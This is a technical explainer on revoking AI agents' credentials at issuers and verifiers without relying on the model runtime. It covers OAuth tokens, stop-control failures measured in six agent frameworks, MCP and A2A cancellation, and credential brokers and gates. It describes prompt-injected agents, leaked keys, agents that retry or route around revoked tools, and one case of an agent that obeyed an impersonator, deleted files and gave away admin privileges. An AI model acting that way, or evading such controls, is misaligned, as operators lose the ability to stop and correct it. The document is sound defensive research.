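# Revoking AI agents' credentials without relying on the model runtime, and how far agent identity standards support it

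## Agents, credentials and the systems that check them

An AI agent is software that repeatedly calls a language model and acts on outside systems according to the model's output. It may send e-mail, change a database or install programs on a server. These systems accept its requests because it presents a credential, such as an access token, a certificate or an API key, which proves who a program is or what it may do. Revocation invalidates a credential, or the grant of authority behind it, before it would have expired. Operators revoke credentials when an agent misbehaves, when an attacker has stolen a credential, and sometimes when a task is over.

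An operator can try to end an agent's access by stopping the model runtime, which is the set of processes that run the model and the agent loop around it. But this relies on the same software that may have failed. With revocation, the services that issue and check the agent's credentials stop accepting them, whatever the runtime does. The standards for revocation mostly predate agents, and the main one, OAuth 2.0, dates from 2012.

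Suppose a company authorises two orchestrating agents. Agent A plans feature releases on a release manager's authority, and agent B plans urgent security repairs on a security manager's authority. Both hand installation to a shared deployment agent, C. To direct customer traffic to a newly installed version, C calls agent D, which belongs to an outside hosting provider. Authority passes from the managers to A and B, then to C and on to D, in a sequence of grants called a delegation chain. If the company finds that A has been following instructions that an outsider planted in a document, it will want to withdraw everything A could do without stopping B's repairs, which is difficult because C works for both agents.

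### One tool call, from the model to the outside service

Suppose B has asked C to install a repaired version of the payment program. C's runtime sends the language model the task and a list of tools, each with a name and a format for its arguments. The model's reply contains a structured block naming the deployment tool and the version to install. *How tool use works*, from Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, states that the model runs nothing itself. The application reads the block, carries out the operation and puts the result into its next request to the model. This loop repeats as long as the model's replies end in tool requests.

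C's runtime uses the credential only after the model has produced its output. It builds an HTTP request to the deployment service, fetches an access token from memory or a secret store, and puts the token in the request's header. The deployment service checks the token, then either installs the version or returns an error. The model takes no part in this check and never needs to see the token. The service cannot tell from the token whether a model, an ordinary script or a thief composed the request. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, likewise treats a model's choice of a tool as a proposal that another component has to authorise.

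Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between models and outside tools or data. Its authorisation rules are optional. When a networked tool server follows them, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires the client to send its token with every HTTP request. The server must check that the token was issued for it, and must reject an invalid or expired token with a 401 error. This helps with revocation because each tool call gives the server another chance to refuse.

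Some tool calls are not checked at that point. A tool server on the agent's own machine, which exchanges text with the agent through standard input and output, takes its credentials from the environment (settings on that machine). The first real check may then happen at whatever outside service the tool contacts. Some tools, such as web search, can run on Anthropic's servers, outside the operator's machines. A remote tool server may also connect to another platform, such as GitHub, and need its own credential there. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, observed that MCP had not fully standardised this second step and that it often relied on custom code. Cancelling C's token cuts off access to the tool server, but the server's own credential for the platform stays valid.

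### The OAuth roles

Before OAuth, someone who wanted one online service to use another on her behalf gave the first service her password for the second. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists revocation among the problems with this practice, because she could cut off one service only by changing the password, which also cut off every other service that used it. OAuth instead gives each service its own tokens.

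The framework has four roles. In Hardt's example, a user (the "resource owner") lets a printing service (the client) fetch her photographs from a photo-sharing site (the resource server). An authorization server obtains her approval and issues a token to the client, and the photo-sharing site accepts the token and releases the photographs. In the company's case, the release manager is the user, A is the client, the company's identity service is the authorization server, and whichever service A calls is the resource server. "Issuer" and "verifier" are plainer words for the authorization server and the resource server, and they also fit certificates and API keys.

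The client here is the agent's runtime, since the runtime holds the token. South treats an agent as a client application and calls for separate proofs that the agent software is what it claims to be and that the user delegated the permission. South found that, in practice, services often cannot distinguish an agent's actions from the user's. This also makes revocation harder, because a service that receives only the release manager's identity cannot refuse A without locking out the manager. OAuth also lets a client act on its own behalf, with no user behind the request.

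MCP builds on OAuth 2.1. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2023) is intended to replace the 2012 OAuth 2.0 text. The July 2026 edition of the MCP rules still cites it as an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) that expires after six months and is not a standard.

### Tokens, keys and certificates

An access token represents specific permissions for a set period, and the client presents it to the verifier. When it expires, the client uses a refresh token, which it sends only to the issuer, to get a new one. Access tokens can therefore be short-lived without involving the user in each renewal. The client must also return to the issuer regularly, and the issuer can refuse to issue another token.

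To use a refresh token, an agent such as A usually has to authenticate to the issuer with a client credential, either a secret string or a private key. Hardt points out that changing this one credential is much faster than revoking a set of refresh tokens. The change stops the agent from getting new access tokens, but those already issued continue to work. SPIFFE and WIMSE, two efforts to standardise how running programs are identified, deal with how a program gets such a credential.

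API keys are simpler but harder to control. An API key is a long secret string that a service gives to an account holder, often with no expiry date. Surapani and colleagues rate its permissions as coarse and its revocation as manual and irregular. If several agents share a key, cancelling it cuts them all off.

A certificate is a statement, signed by a certificate authority, that a particular public key belongs to a particular name. The program that owns the certificate keeps the matching private key and proves it has that key by signing fresh data when it opens a connection, so someone who copies only the certificate cannot impersonate the program.

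API keys and ordinary access tokens lack that protection. They are bearer credentials, which work for whoever holds them, and the Model Context Protocol (2026) security guidance warns that they can be stolen from the client's storage or from a server's caches and logs. An issuer can instead bind a token to a key, so that the verifier accepts the token only with proof that the sender controls the private key. A thief who finds only the token in a log file then cannot use it. Key binding gives much less protection against an attacker inside the runtime, who can use the private key without copying it. As Surapani and colleagues note, possession of a key is also no evidence that anyone authorised the task. The operator therefore still needs a way to revoke the credential.

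### Checking a signature or looking up a record

Hardt's framework permits two designs for an access token, and the choice between them largely decides how fast revocation can work.

A signed token contains the authorisation itself. It typically lists the issuer, the client, the intended verifier, the permissions and the expiry time, and carries the issuer's digital signature. The verifier obtains the issuer's public key in advance. For each request, it checks the signature, confirms that it is the intended verifier, checks that the token has not expired and reads the permissions. It does not need to contact the issuer, so checks are quick and can continue during an outage. However, cancelling the token in the issuer's database has no effect at the verifier. If a token lasts 60 minutes and the company revokes it after 10, a verifier that checks only the signature and the contents will accept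 it for another 50.

An opaque token is a string with no readable content, so the verifier has to look it up, usually by checking with the issuer whether the token is still active and what it permits. Revocation can then take effect at the next request, provided the verifier does not reuse an earlier answer. These checks add an exchange to each request and make the verifier depend on the issuer being up. If the issuer does not respond, the verifier must either refuse the request (fail closed) or allow it (fail open), and failing open gives attackers a reason to take the issuer offline.

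The revocation delay is the time from the decision to revoke a credential until the last moment any verifier accepts it. OAuth 2.0 alone sets no limit on this delay. Hardt left communication between issuer and verifier outside the scope of the 2012 framework, so the means of sending a revocation between them had to come from elsewhere.

### What the four agents hold

The company in the example uses a mixture of credentials, as most companies would.

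| Agent | Credential | Verifier | Who can cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | An API key each for the language model | Model provider | Model provider, at the company's request |
| A, B and C | A private key each, to authenticate to the company's issuer | Company's issuer | Company's issuer |
| A | Signed access token for C, with a refresh token, from the release manager's grant | C | Company's issuer |
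| B | Signed access token for C, with a refresh token, from the security manager's grant | C | Company's issuer |
| C | Two signed access tokens for the deployment service, one for A's work and one for B's | Deployment service | Company's issuer |
| C | API key for an outside monitoring service, shared by all its work | Monitoring service | Monitoring service, at the company's request |
| C | Certificate and private key for the connection to D | Hosting provider | Company's certificate authority; the provider can also refuse it |
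| C | Opaque access token for D | D | Hosting provider's issuer |
| D | Credentials for the provider's own network | Hosting provider | Hosting provider |

C appears on both sides of this table, as a verifier when A and B call it and as a client when it calls the deployment service. It should not forward the token it received, and the MCP rules forbid tool servers from doing so. C instead gets a separate token for the next service through token exchange, in which a client trades one token for another at the issuer.

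With separate tokens for A's work and B's work, the company can cancel one without cancelling the other, which the shared API key does not allow. However, *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) argues that OAuth revocation invalidates only the named token, and that effects already accepted under it and authority derived from it need separate treatment. The company also cannot cancel what D holds at the hosting provider, because the provider is its own trust domain, a set of systems that accept identities from one issuer.

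### Four places to stop an agent

The company can try to stop C at the model, the runtime, the issuer or the verifier.

If the model provider stops answering C's requests, for instance because the company has cancelled C's API key for the model, C gets no further tool requests from that model. The runtime may still carry out tool requests it has already received, or switch to a different provider. A thief who holds C's access token can use it without the model.

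At the runtime, someone can cancel the run or kill the process. This is often sensible, but *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) found that the stop controls of six widely used agent frameworks do not reliably prevent every external effect. Even when the stop works, the agent's credentials remain valid after the process ends.

The issuer can refuse to give C new tokens and can mark C's old ones as revoked. It is the natural place for an operator to act because one decision covers every service that relies on the issuer. However, a verifier can keep accepting a signed token until it expires, even after the issuer revokes it.

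Of the four, only the verifier stands directly between the agent and the action, and it can refuse the request. Its refusal covers only its own service, so C, once barred from the deployment service, could still use its monitoring key. The refusal also works only if every action with an outside effect passes through the check, a condition security engineers call complete mediation. It also does not undo late effects, which are outside actions that complete after revocation because a service had already accepted, queued or prepared them.

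*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study, uses a different breakdown, with six sites where a running agent can be halted: the model, the interfaces to tools, the program's server, the model's servers, the computing hardware and the power supply. Perez finds that each halt is partial and that different firms control the sites. In this breakdown, the issuer and the verifier both fall under the interfaces to tools, which the deployer typically controls. For revocation it is useful to separate them, because a verifier can still accept a signed token after the issuer has revoked it. Perez warns that a program that loses access to a tool may retry, substitute another tool or take another route. This applies whether access is cut off at the issuer or the verifier, so cancelling a single credential is rarely enough.

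Surapani and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a check near the model has more information about the task but less power to enforce, while a check near the resource is hard to get around but often has only the identity of the credential's holder. The deployment service can reliably refuse C, but whether it can refuse only the work that C does for A depends on what C's token contains.

### What "independent of the model runtime" means

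A revocation method is independent of the model runtime if the operator can use it to withdraw access when the runtime is compromised, when it is unreachable and when it is still running. Each of these conditions rules out different methods.

If an attacker controls the runtime, the operator cannot rely on an instruction to delete its tokens, because the runtime can report success and keep a copy. If the runtime is unreachable, the operator's command never arrives, though the runtime may still have a working connection to the deployment service. While it is running, it will keep presenting its tokens and requesting new ones, so revocation cannot wait for the process to exit. A stop button inside the agent framework therefore cannot guarantee revocation. An issuer can block future tokens by refusing renewal, and a verifier that looks up each token can block current ones too, as long as neither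 relies on the runtime's reports.

Independence also comes in degrees, according to what the runtime and the revoking system have in common.

The weakest degree is a separate process. A small program next to C's runtime could hold the tokens and attach them to outgoing requests, so C never has them in memory. The program would survive a crash or a bug in the agent loop, but not an attacker who gains control of the machine, since both processes run there.

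With a separate administrator, the issuer or the token-holding program runs under an account that neither the agent nor the team operating it can change. This matters particularly for C, which installs software. If C's deployment rights extend to the servers that run the company's issuer, C can replace the issuer even though the two are separate processes on separate machines.

A check run by a separate organisation is the most independent. The hosting provider can refuse C even if an attacker has taken over the company's whole identity system. Such a refusal needs no help from the agent's operator, as a case in July 2026 showed. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, stopped an intrusion by agents that OpenAI was testing, and by Perez's account did so without knowing where the intrusion came from. But a company that relies on its hosting provider has less control, because it has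 to ask the provider to act, convince it that the request is genuine, and wait.

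## Why stopping the agent's software does not end its access

An agent's authority remains after the process using it ends, and the runtime's own stop controls do not reliably block actions. The runtime also reads text written by outsiders, so it may be the component that has gone wrong. To be sure of ending the agent's access, an operator therefore has to withdraw it at the issuer or the verifier. This applies even if the model does not resist shutdown.

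### What the process leaves behind

Suppose the company discovers the planted instructions and kills A's process. A may already have asked C for three installations, and C may have put two of them in the deployment service's queue. A may also have set a timer for a midnight release or registered a webhook, which is an address that an outside service calls when an event occurs. The installations, the release and the webhook calls can all go ahead without A's process, and A's tokens stay valid after the process ends.

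Zhu and Wang, in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, use "carrier" to mean anything that can preserve authority, pass it on or exercise it. Carriers include child processes, delegated credentials, queue records, timers, webhooks, reservations and retry records. In their example, a remote worker serves two independent sources of authority. Work for one of them puts a message in a durable queue and makes a reservation with a provider. The operator then cancels the task and gets a success response, revokes the token that started the work, and sees the local process exit. The remote worker can still pick up the message and turn the reservation into a completed action.

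An agent's authority can also outlast the task it was meant for while the process keeps running. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, describes work on "lingering authority", where a permission granted for one subtask remains valid after that subtask ends. One system in the survey, PORTICO, issues time-limited permission tokens and withdraws them as soon as the subtask ends.

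### Stop controls in six agent frameworks

Leftover authority would matter less if operators could rely on the runtime to do nothing more after a stop. In a July 2026 preprint, Khan, an independent researcher, tested this on six open-source agent frameworks, the software that runs the agent loop. The tests were small programs that used ordinary functions in place of tools and called no language model, so the results reflect the framework's behavior and not a model's output. Each program wrote to a log at the point where an action could no longer be undone, such as the request that captures a payment. Before each test, Khan defined what would count as a failure.

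The standard was what Khan calls a barrier contract, with four clauses:

- Approval: no action subject to the stop executes between the pause for approval and the person's decision.
- Rejection: a rejected action never executes.
- Resumption: each action executes at most once, even if the run pauses and resumes.
- Cancellation and timeout: once the caller sees that the run has stopped, no further action of that run takes effect.

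No framework formally guarantees all this. Khan inferred the contract from the names of the controls, the documentation and practitioners' advice to one another. The study therefore measures the gap between what operators are likely to assume and what they get. Khan leaves it to the developers to say which gaps are bugs.

| Framework | Acts during an approval pause | Repeats an action on resuming | Acts after cancellation | Acts after a timeout |
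|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.7 (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the tool runs on a worker thread | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows (core 0.14.23) | Yes | No | Yes, if the tool runs on a worker thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework (core 1.10.0) | Yes | No | Yes, if the tool runs on a worker thread | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.17.7 | Yes | No | Yes, if the tool runs on a worker thread | No |
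| CrewAI 1.15.1 | No approval step before actions | No result | Yes, if the tool runs on a worker thread | Completes the action, then reports the timeout |
| LangGraph.js 1.4.7 (Node) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The approval failure occurs when a framework runs several branches of a plan at once. Suppose C asks the release manager to approve an installation and, in the same step, redirects customer traffic to the new version. The framework pauses the branch with the approval request but keeps running the other, so the traffic has already moved by the time the manager says no. All five frameworks that ask for approval before an action behaved this way, so they failed the rejection clause too. Khan also ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows on LangGraph. All 577 actions in the same step as the approval request executed during the pause. None of the 694 actions that came in later steps or depended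 on the approval did.

Repeated actions have a different cause. When a paused run resumes, both versions of LangGraph restart the interrupted step from the beginning, so anything the step did before the pause happens twice. Three other frameworks save completed work and do not repeat it.

Whether cancellation works depends on how the programmer wrote the tool. In all five Python frameworks, a tool running on a worker thread, which is a separate line of execution that the framework cannot interrupt, completed its action after the caller had seen the cancellation. Tools written in Python's asynchronous style stopped cleanly in the three frameworks where Khan tested them, but asynchronous tools on Node kept running. An operator cannot tell from a cancel button which kind of tool is running.

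The frameworks differed most in how they handled timeouts. LangGraph and Microsoft's framework have no timeout of their own for a run, so Khan set a deadline in the surrounding program, and the actions took effect after it had passed. OpenAI's kit avoids this problem because it does not allow its timeout to be attached to a tool that it could not interrupt.

Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, an engine for long-running jobs that keeps a record of completed steps. Temporal prevented repeated actions, but an action in one branch could still run while another branch was waiting for approval, and an action that had timed out could still finish. A cancelled tool stopped only if it regularly reported back to Temporal, which delivers cancellations through those reports. Temporal's documentation describes this behaviour and does not suggest that one branch waits for another.

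The cancellation and timeout results matter most for revocation. They show that an operator's screen can display "cancelled" before the agent's last action has happened, even with no attacker and no misbehaving model. Khan ranks these failures as less severe than the approval failure because each lets through only the one action already in progress, so the study is not evidence that agents keep running freely after a stop. The study is a single-author preprint that tested particular releases of open-source software. Khan also built a fix, an external gate called SoundGate, and so has some interest in finding faults, but the test programs come with the study for others to rerun.

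### How often real models trigger the approval failure

The approval failure can occur only if a model requests another tool call in the same turn as an action that requires approval. Khan wrote ten tasks that made this possible and ran each 100 times per model. GPT-4o made both requests in the same turn in 14% of runs, Llama 3.3 70B in 8%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 2% and DeepSeek V4 Flash in none. Rates varied widely by task, and GPT-4o's was 75% on one clean-up task.

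Khan then connected four models to LangGraph and ran three of the tasks most likely to cause the failure, with 300 runs per model. In 215 of the 1,200 runs, an action went ahead while the run was waiting for approval. This happened in 133 runs with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama, 26 with Claude and none with a DeepSeek model. Every time a model issued the combination, the framework executed the action during the pause. Because Khan chose high-risk tasks, the overall rate of 18% is not an estimate for ordinary use.

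The risk looks much lower on ordinary tasks. Khan examined 431 turns with tool calls from τ-bench, a benchmark of retail and airline customer service that other researchers wrote. The two models tested mostly looked things up in parallel and made changes one at a time. None of the 71 batches that included an action needing approval also included a harmless lookup, the pairing that the ten written tasks had tested for. GPT-4o put two changes in one batch in 9 of its 52 cases, and Claude never did. Khan calls the gap latent, meaning that the framework doesn't prevent it but the models' habits keep it from showing.

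That behavior depends on the task. When Khan gave GPT-4o jobs with two independent changes, such as deploying a program and notifying a team, it requested both in one turn in all 500 runs. C's job of installing software and redirecting traffic is closer to these jobs than to customer service, so a deployment agent may be more exposed than the benchmark suggests. Models newer than GPT-4o may also behave differently.

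Khan found 13 public reports of these kinds of failure from users of three frameworks. Six were about repeated actions, five about parallel approval requests and two about cancellation. None described an action that took place while someone was still deciding, so the evidence for that failure comes from Khan's own experiments.

### Cancelling a task at another agent or tool

Much of C's work runs on tool servers and at D, and a framework's stop control does not stop the work there. The protocols that connect agents to tools and to one another have operations for cancelling such work, but their current specifications define a cancellation as a request, which the receiving system may decline or be unable to carry out.

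For an ordinary MCP tool call, Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) sets different rules for each type of connection. Over HTTP, the client cancels by closing the response stream, and the server must treat the disconnection as a cancellation. On a local connection, the client sends a cancellation notice, and the server should then stop processing but is not required to. It may ignore the notice if the work is complete or if it cannot cancel the request. A server that does cancel should send no response, and the client should ignore any that arrives. An agent that follows these rules may therefore never learn whether the action happened.

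Longer jobs can use an MCP extension called Tasks, which the Model Context Protocol guide for C# programmers ties to the July 2026 revision or later. The server returns a task number and works in the background while the client checks on progress. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* advises clients to store the number so they can resume checking after a crash. Killing C's process therefore leaves the task running, by design. If C does send a cancel request, the server must acknowledge it but need not stop the work, and the task may still end as "completed". The client may delete its record of the task as soon as it sends the request, without checking the outcome.

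C might reach D through Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for handing tasks from one agent to another. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* states that the server attempts to cancel a task on request, but success is not guaranteed. This operation is called CancelTask in version 1.0, according to a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for agent software. The server can return an error if the task has finished or cannot be cancelled at that stage. Otherwise it returns the task with its updated status, which is more informative than MCP's empty acknowledgement. Google offers A2A on its cloud platform, and Google Cloud's *Method* page for the cancel operation states that callers should expect no more updates about the task if the agent supports cancellation, but the lack of updates does not mean that the work has stopped.

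This is a reasonable way to design a protocol because, as *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* points out, remote work may already have passed a point of no return when a cancel request arrives. But canceling a task does not withdraw access. The request names a task and does not affect the credential, so C could cancel one task at D and start another a second later with the same token. The request also normally comes from the agent's runtime, and a compromised runtime can withhold it.

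### When the runtime is the faulty component

An agent's runtime takes in e-mails, web pages, documents and tool output, and the model may follow instructions hidden in any of them. Some of the security research that Rashidi surveys therefore treats the model as untrusted and puts the protections in the system around it.

The software around the model also has faults. Rashidi checked four published vulnerabilities, all since patched, against the US government's vulnerability database. Two were in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and one of these let a malicious code repository extract data, including API keys, before the user had agreed to trust the repository. Installing the patch fixes the vulnerability, but neither the patch nor stopping the agent cancels a key that has already leaked.

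A stop command that the agent itself interprets can also be used against the agent's owner. Perez recounts a case in which a stranger only changed his display name to match the owner's, and the agent shut itself down, deleted its files and gave him its administrative privileges. The owner lost control because the agent was too willing to obey. Perez concludes that neither training nor instructions can reliably enforce a stop, which requires controls that the agent cannot alter, disable or get around.

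Framework developers could fix the faults that Khan found, and the clean results in the table suggest that at least some fixes are practical. But even a stop button that always worked would leave A's tokens valid, so access would still have to be revoked at the issuer or the verifier.

### Objections

Killing the agent's process immediately is worthwhile because an operator with access to the machine can do it in seconds, while a signed token may remain valid for an hour. Revocation is still necessary because the operator can kill only the processes they can find and reach, and many systems restart a failed process automatically. A restarted agent will request new tokens, and an issuer that has not been notified of the problem will supply them.

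Some platforms combine stopping an agent with revoking its credentials. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a paper on legal infrastructure for agents, describes NVIDIA's OpenShell, a runtime that keeps each agent in a sandbox (a confined environment). Restarting a sandbox invalidates its old credentials, including any stolen copies, and issues fresh ones. Because the restarted agent regains its access, a restart is the wrong response when the agent itself is the problem. Deleting the sandbox cuts off the program that supervises the agent, so a frozen agent cannot resume.

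Revocation can also break legitimate work. If C loses its token halfway through an installation, some servers may run the new version of the payment program and others the old one. Killing C at that point would leave the same mix of versions. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites the legal scholar Kolt's observation that terminating an agent can be costly or impractical when much depends on it. It is better to revoke less at a time. Surapani and colleagues describe four states for an agent's identity: registered, active, suspended and retired. Suspension lets an operator cut off access while investigating and restore it later, and it preserves the record of what the agent did.

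How much legitimate work can continue depends largely on choices made before the incident. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes that revoking one grant should invalidate every credential derived from it, including those of sub-agents. C's token for B's work would remain valid under this arrangement. With the shared monitoring key, the company would have to either leave A's work with access to the monitoring service or remove that access from B's work too.

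A third objection, that revocation does not stop local computation, is correct. Without any valid token, C's runtime can still use the processor, read and change files on its machine, and search them for other credentials. It can also send data to any website that accepts it without a login, unless the network blocks the connection. If C holds customer records in memory, cancelling its token for the customer database does not remove them. The operator also has to kill the process or disconnect the machine from the network.

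The hardest case is an agent that runs on another company's platform, where that company may control both the runtime and the credentials. Khan's study does not cover such platforms, because they offer no local runtime to test. The customer's options depend on who runs the services the agent uses. If a hosted version of A called the customer's own deployment service, the customer could refuse its requests there, whatever the platform did. If A used only the platform's own e-mail and storage, the customer would have to rely on the platform to cut it off.

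When the platform also owns the credential issuer, revocation still protects against a faulty or compromised agent if separate administrators run the issuer. It does not protect the customer if the platform is slow to act, refuses, or has lost control of its systems. A customer who wants protection in those cases needs at least one verifier that someone other than the platform controls.

### Which stop is needed for what

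The right way to stop an agent depends on what the operator needs to end. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* compares what cancellation, process exit and token revocation each establish, and the table is partly based on that comparison.

| What has to end | What the operator should do | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Computation on the agent's machine | Kill the process and prevent a restart | Remote tasks, queued jobs, any use of copied credentials |
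| One task at a tool server or another agent | Send a cancel request and check the task's final status | The task, if the server cannot or does not stop it, and all other access |
| The agent's access to an outside service | Revoke at the issuer, and have the verifier refuse signed tokens that have not expired | Local computation, and work that the service has already accepted |
| A thief's use of a copied credential | Revoke at the issuer or the verifier | Whatever the thief has already done or taken |
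| Queued jobs, timers and reservations | Cancel or block them at the service that holds them | Actions that are already complete |

If A is stuck in a loop that wastes processor time and touches nothing outside its machine, killing it is enough. If A's key has leaked but A is working normally, the company should replace the key and can leave the process running. In the case of the planted instructions, the company should kill A and have the issuer refuse it new tokens at the same moment, because a delay in either gives A or its restarted copy time to act. The company should then have C and the deployment service refuse the tokens already issued for A's work, and it should search the queue for jobs that A requested.

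## Keeping credentials and checks outside the runtime

Revoking A's tokens takes several steps because A's runtime holds copies of them, and each copy works until the verifiers refuse it. The company can avoid much of this work by keeping the credentials out of the runtime. A credential broker, also called a custodian or proxy, stores the credentials and makes calls to outside services for the agent. An effect gate only decides whether an action may go ahead, and the tool carries it out.

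Credentials that agents hold do leak. *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit that found credential leaks in 520 of 17,022 agent skills (packages of instructions and code). The paper's Secret-Use Delegation Protocol sets out in detail how a broker can work.

### How a credential broker handles a request

Suppose C wants to change an alert at the outside monitoring service, which accepts only an API key. Under the protocol, the request goes through five steps:

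1. C's runtime builds the request it would normally send, but puts a reference to the key where the key belongs. The monitoring service would not accept the reference.
2. The broker turns the request into an exact description of the operation, covering the credential, the method, a hash of the content and every field that affects what the request can do. It also creates a random value that works once and expires within minutes.
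3. The person whose authority C is using reads the description on their own device and approves it with a passkey. The device signs the description and the random value together.
4. The broker checks the signature against the operation it is about to perform.
5. The broker inserts the real key, makes the call and returns only the result to C.

The signed value is β = H(label ‖ r ‖ H(o)), where o is the operation's description, r is the random value, H is a hash function, ‖ joins two strings, and the label is fixed text marking the purpose. If anyone changes the operation after the approval, the broker computes a different β and the signature check fails. An attacker can't reuse an old approval because the broker deletes r at its first use. The passkey also produces the key that unlocks the broker's stored credentials, so a thief who copies the broker's disk can't read them.

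People cannot approve every routine call, so a grant can cover one use, a fixed number of uses, or unlimited use until an expiry date. Yu and colleagues suggest single-use grants for high-stakes actions and standing grants for low-risk, repeated actions such as reading an inbox.

In their benchmark, a call through the broker took 1.21 milliseconds, against 0.45 for a direct call. Everything ran on one machine, with software in place of a real passkey and nobody reading the requests. The result shows that the cryptography adds little delay, but the time and effort human approval takes in real workloads remain unmeasured.

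### Revoking a grant at the broker

To revoke a standing grant, the operator deletes it at the broker, which then refuses the next request. The operator does not have to recover the API key from the runtime, because the runtime never had it. For the monitoring key that C shares across all its work, the broker can keep one key with separate grants for A's work and B's, so the company can delete A's grant without affecting B. Not every broker offers a way to withdraw a single grant. In SUDP, "revoke" removes one of the approver's passkeys instead.

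The runtime still has to prove its identity to the broker, so it holds one credential. But that credential works only at the broker, and a stolen copy is useless once the operator deletes the grants tied to it.

The usual alternative is to give the agent a short-lived token. Yu and colleagues object that any token, even one bound to a key, gives the agent reusable authority, meaning the ability to cause more than one operation at the service. They rated five protocols for delegating authority to agents and found this problem in all five. Their ratings may be biased because the protocols compete with their own design, but the objection follows from where the token is stored.

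| | Short-lived signed token | Credential broker |
|---|---|---|
| What the runtime holds | A token that the outside service accepts | A credential that only the broker accepts |
| When revocation takes effect | When the token expires, unless the verifier looks it up | At the next request |
| What an attacker in the runtime can do before then | Use the token and, if it is a bearer token, copy it for use elsewhere | Send requests through the broker, within the grant |
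| Services that accept only API keys | Does not work | Works |
| If the issuer or broker goes down | Existing tokens work until they expire | All calls stop |

A token that lasts five minutes may be good enough for reading low-risk data. A broker is worth the added complexity for payments, installations and services that issue only permanent keys. A broker can also hold short-lived tokens, which limits the damage if someone breaks into it.

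A broker does not protect secrets in a service's response. Yu and colleagues warn that a response may contain sensitive data or extend the agent's authority. If C can create a new API key at the monitoring service through the broker, the response will give C a key that the broker does not control. The company should exclude such calls from C's grants or have the broker keep the new key.

### Deciding whose request it is and what it needs

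Deleting A's grant works only if the broker can tell A's work from B's. C works for both, and a compromised C could present a request from A as one from B. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that does not rely on the runtime to report which user it is working for. The gateway runs on a separate machine that the agent has no credentials for. Users sign every message they send to the agent, and the gateway verifies the signature and records the message. The runtime must include the latest verified message's identifier with each tool call. The gateway then applies that user's rules on tools, files, web addresses and recipients, and an optional broker attaches the real credential to calls that pass.

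A supposed approval from the security manager in a document has no effect on these rules because it is unsigned. But the gateway does not stop planted instructions from using the current user's authority. If A reads such instructions while working for the release manager, they can make A do anything the release manager's rules allow. A compromised runtime that serves both managers would also have both their message identifiers, so the company would be safer running separate copies of C.

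Kodathala tested 15 language models on eight attack scenarios, running each five times and counting an attack as successful if any run produced the dangerous call. The models that completed all eight scenarios refused between 38% and 100% of them. With the gateway in place, no dangerous call reached a tool. Kodathala acknowledges that a rule forbidding a tool will obviously block it, but the test also shows that the outcome was the same for every model.

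A test on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks that hide instructions in data, also measured how the gateway affected legitimate work. The gateway blocked all seven calls that served the attacker, but it blocked a legitimate first payment to a new recipient too. Both models tested completed 80% of ordinary tasks with the gateway, down from 100% without it. Neither model had let an attack succeed without the gateway, so it did more harm than good on this benchmark.

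In another test, aiAuthZ blocked all nine attack cases. A design that checks only the content of calls blocked four, and one that relies on delegation tokens blocked none. Kodathala built simplified versions of both rivals, so the scores are weak evidence about the original systems. The single-author preprint also does not compare the gateway with similar rules enforced inside the agent's own process, so it does not measure how much security comes from moving the check to another machine.

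MiniScope limits the size of the grant. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes it as choosing permissions that cover the agent's proposed plan. MiniScope then passes the agent's requests through a proxy during a session, so the agent never sees a reusable credential. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), MiniScope ranks permissions by which ones contain others. For example, permission to read and write mail contains permission to read it. When this ranking leaves several candidates, an optimisation program chooses among them using a cost model, so the choice can depend on how the costs are set. The MiniScope paper does not discuss whether there is always a single best answer. A smaller grant limits what an attacker can do before the operator revokes access, but it does not make revocation faster.

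### SoundGate, a gate for outside actions

A broker that checks only permissions can still carry out an action twice, or carry it out after someone has cancelled the run. Khan built SoundGate to prevent the failures measured in the six agent frameworks. SoundGate runs as a separate process. A short wrapper around each tool, 22 lines in Python, submits the action to the gate and performs it only if the gate releases it. The gate identifies each action by its run and by a key that names the action, such as a refund for a particular order. It enforces four rules:

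- Hold until decided: the gate holds an action that needs approval until someone decides.
- Cancel on rejection: a rejected action stays rejected, even if the agent submits it again.
- Deduplicate on replay: the gate releases each action at most once per run.
- Fence on cancellation: after someone cancels a run, the gate drops its held actions and refuses any new ones.

Suppose C submits an installation and a redirection of customer traffic in the same step, and both need approval. The gate holds both, and if the release manager rejects them, neither happens. The company must mark the redirection as needing approval, because the gate releases unmarked actions immediately. Deduplication also fails if the framework generates a new key each time it restarts a step, because the gate will treat the repeat as a new action.

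The fence is the rule closest to revocation. It stops a late action from a cancelled run even when the tool's credential is still valid. But it cannot recall an action that the gate has already released. It also does not cancel the credential, so a thief who copies the tool's token can call the service without going through the gate.

SoundGate blocked every failure that Khan had found in the six frameworks. With the gate in place, no action went ahead during an approval pause in the live tests with real models. Khan also ran 20 customer-service conversations from τ-bench with automatic approval. The gate released all 20 legitimate changes, adding a median delay of 1.1 milliseconds to each, in conversations that lasted more than half a minute. Khan reports that the gate handles about 12,000 admissions a second when it saves decisions to disk before answering so that they survive a crash.

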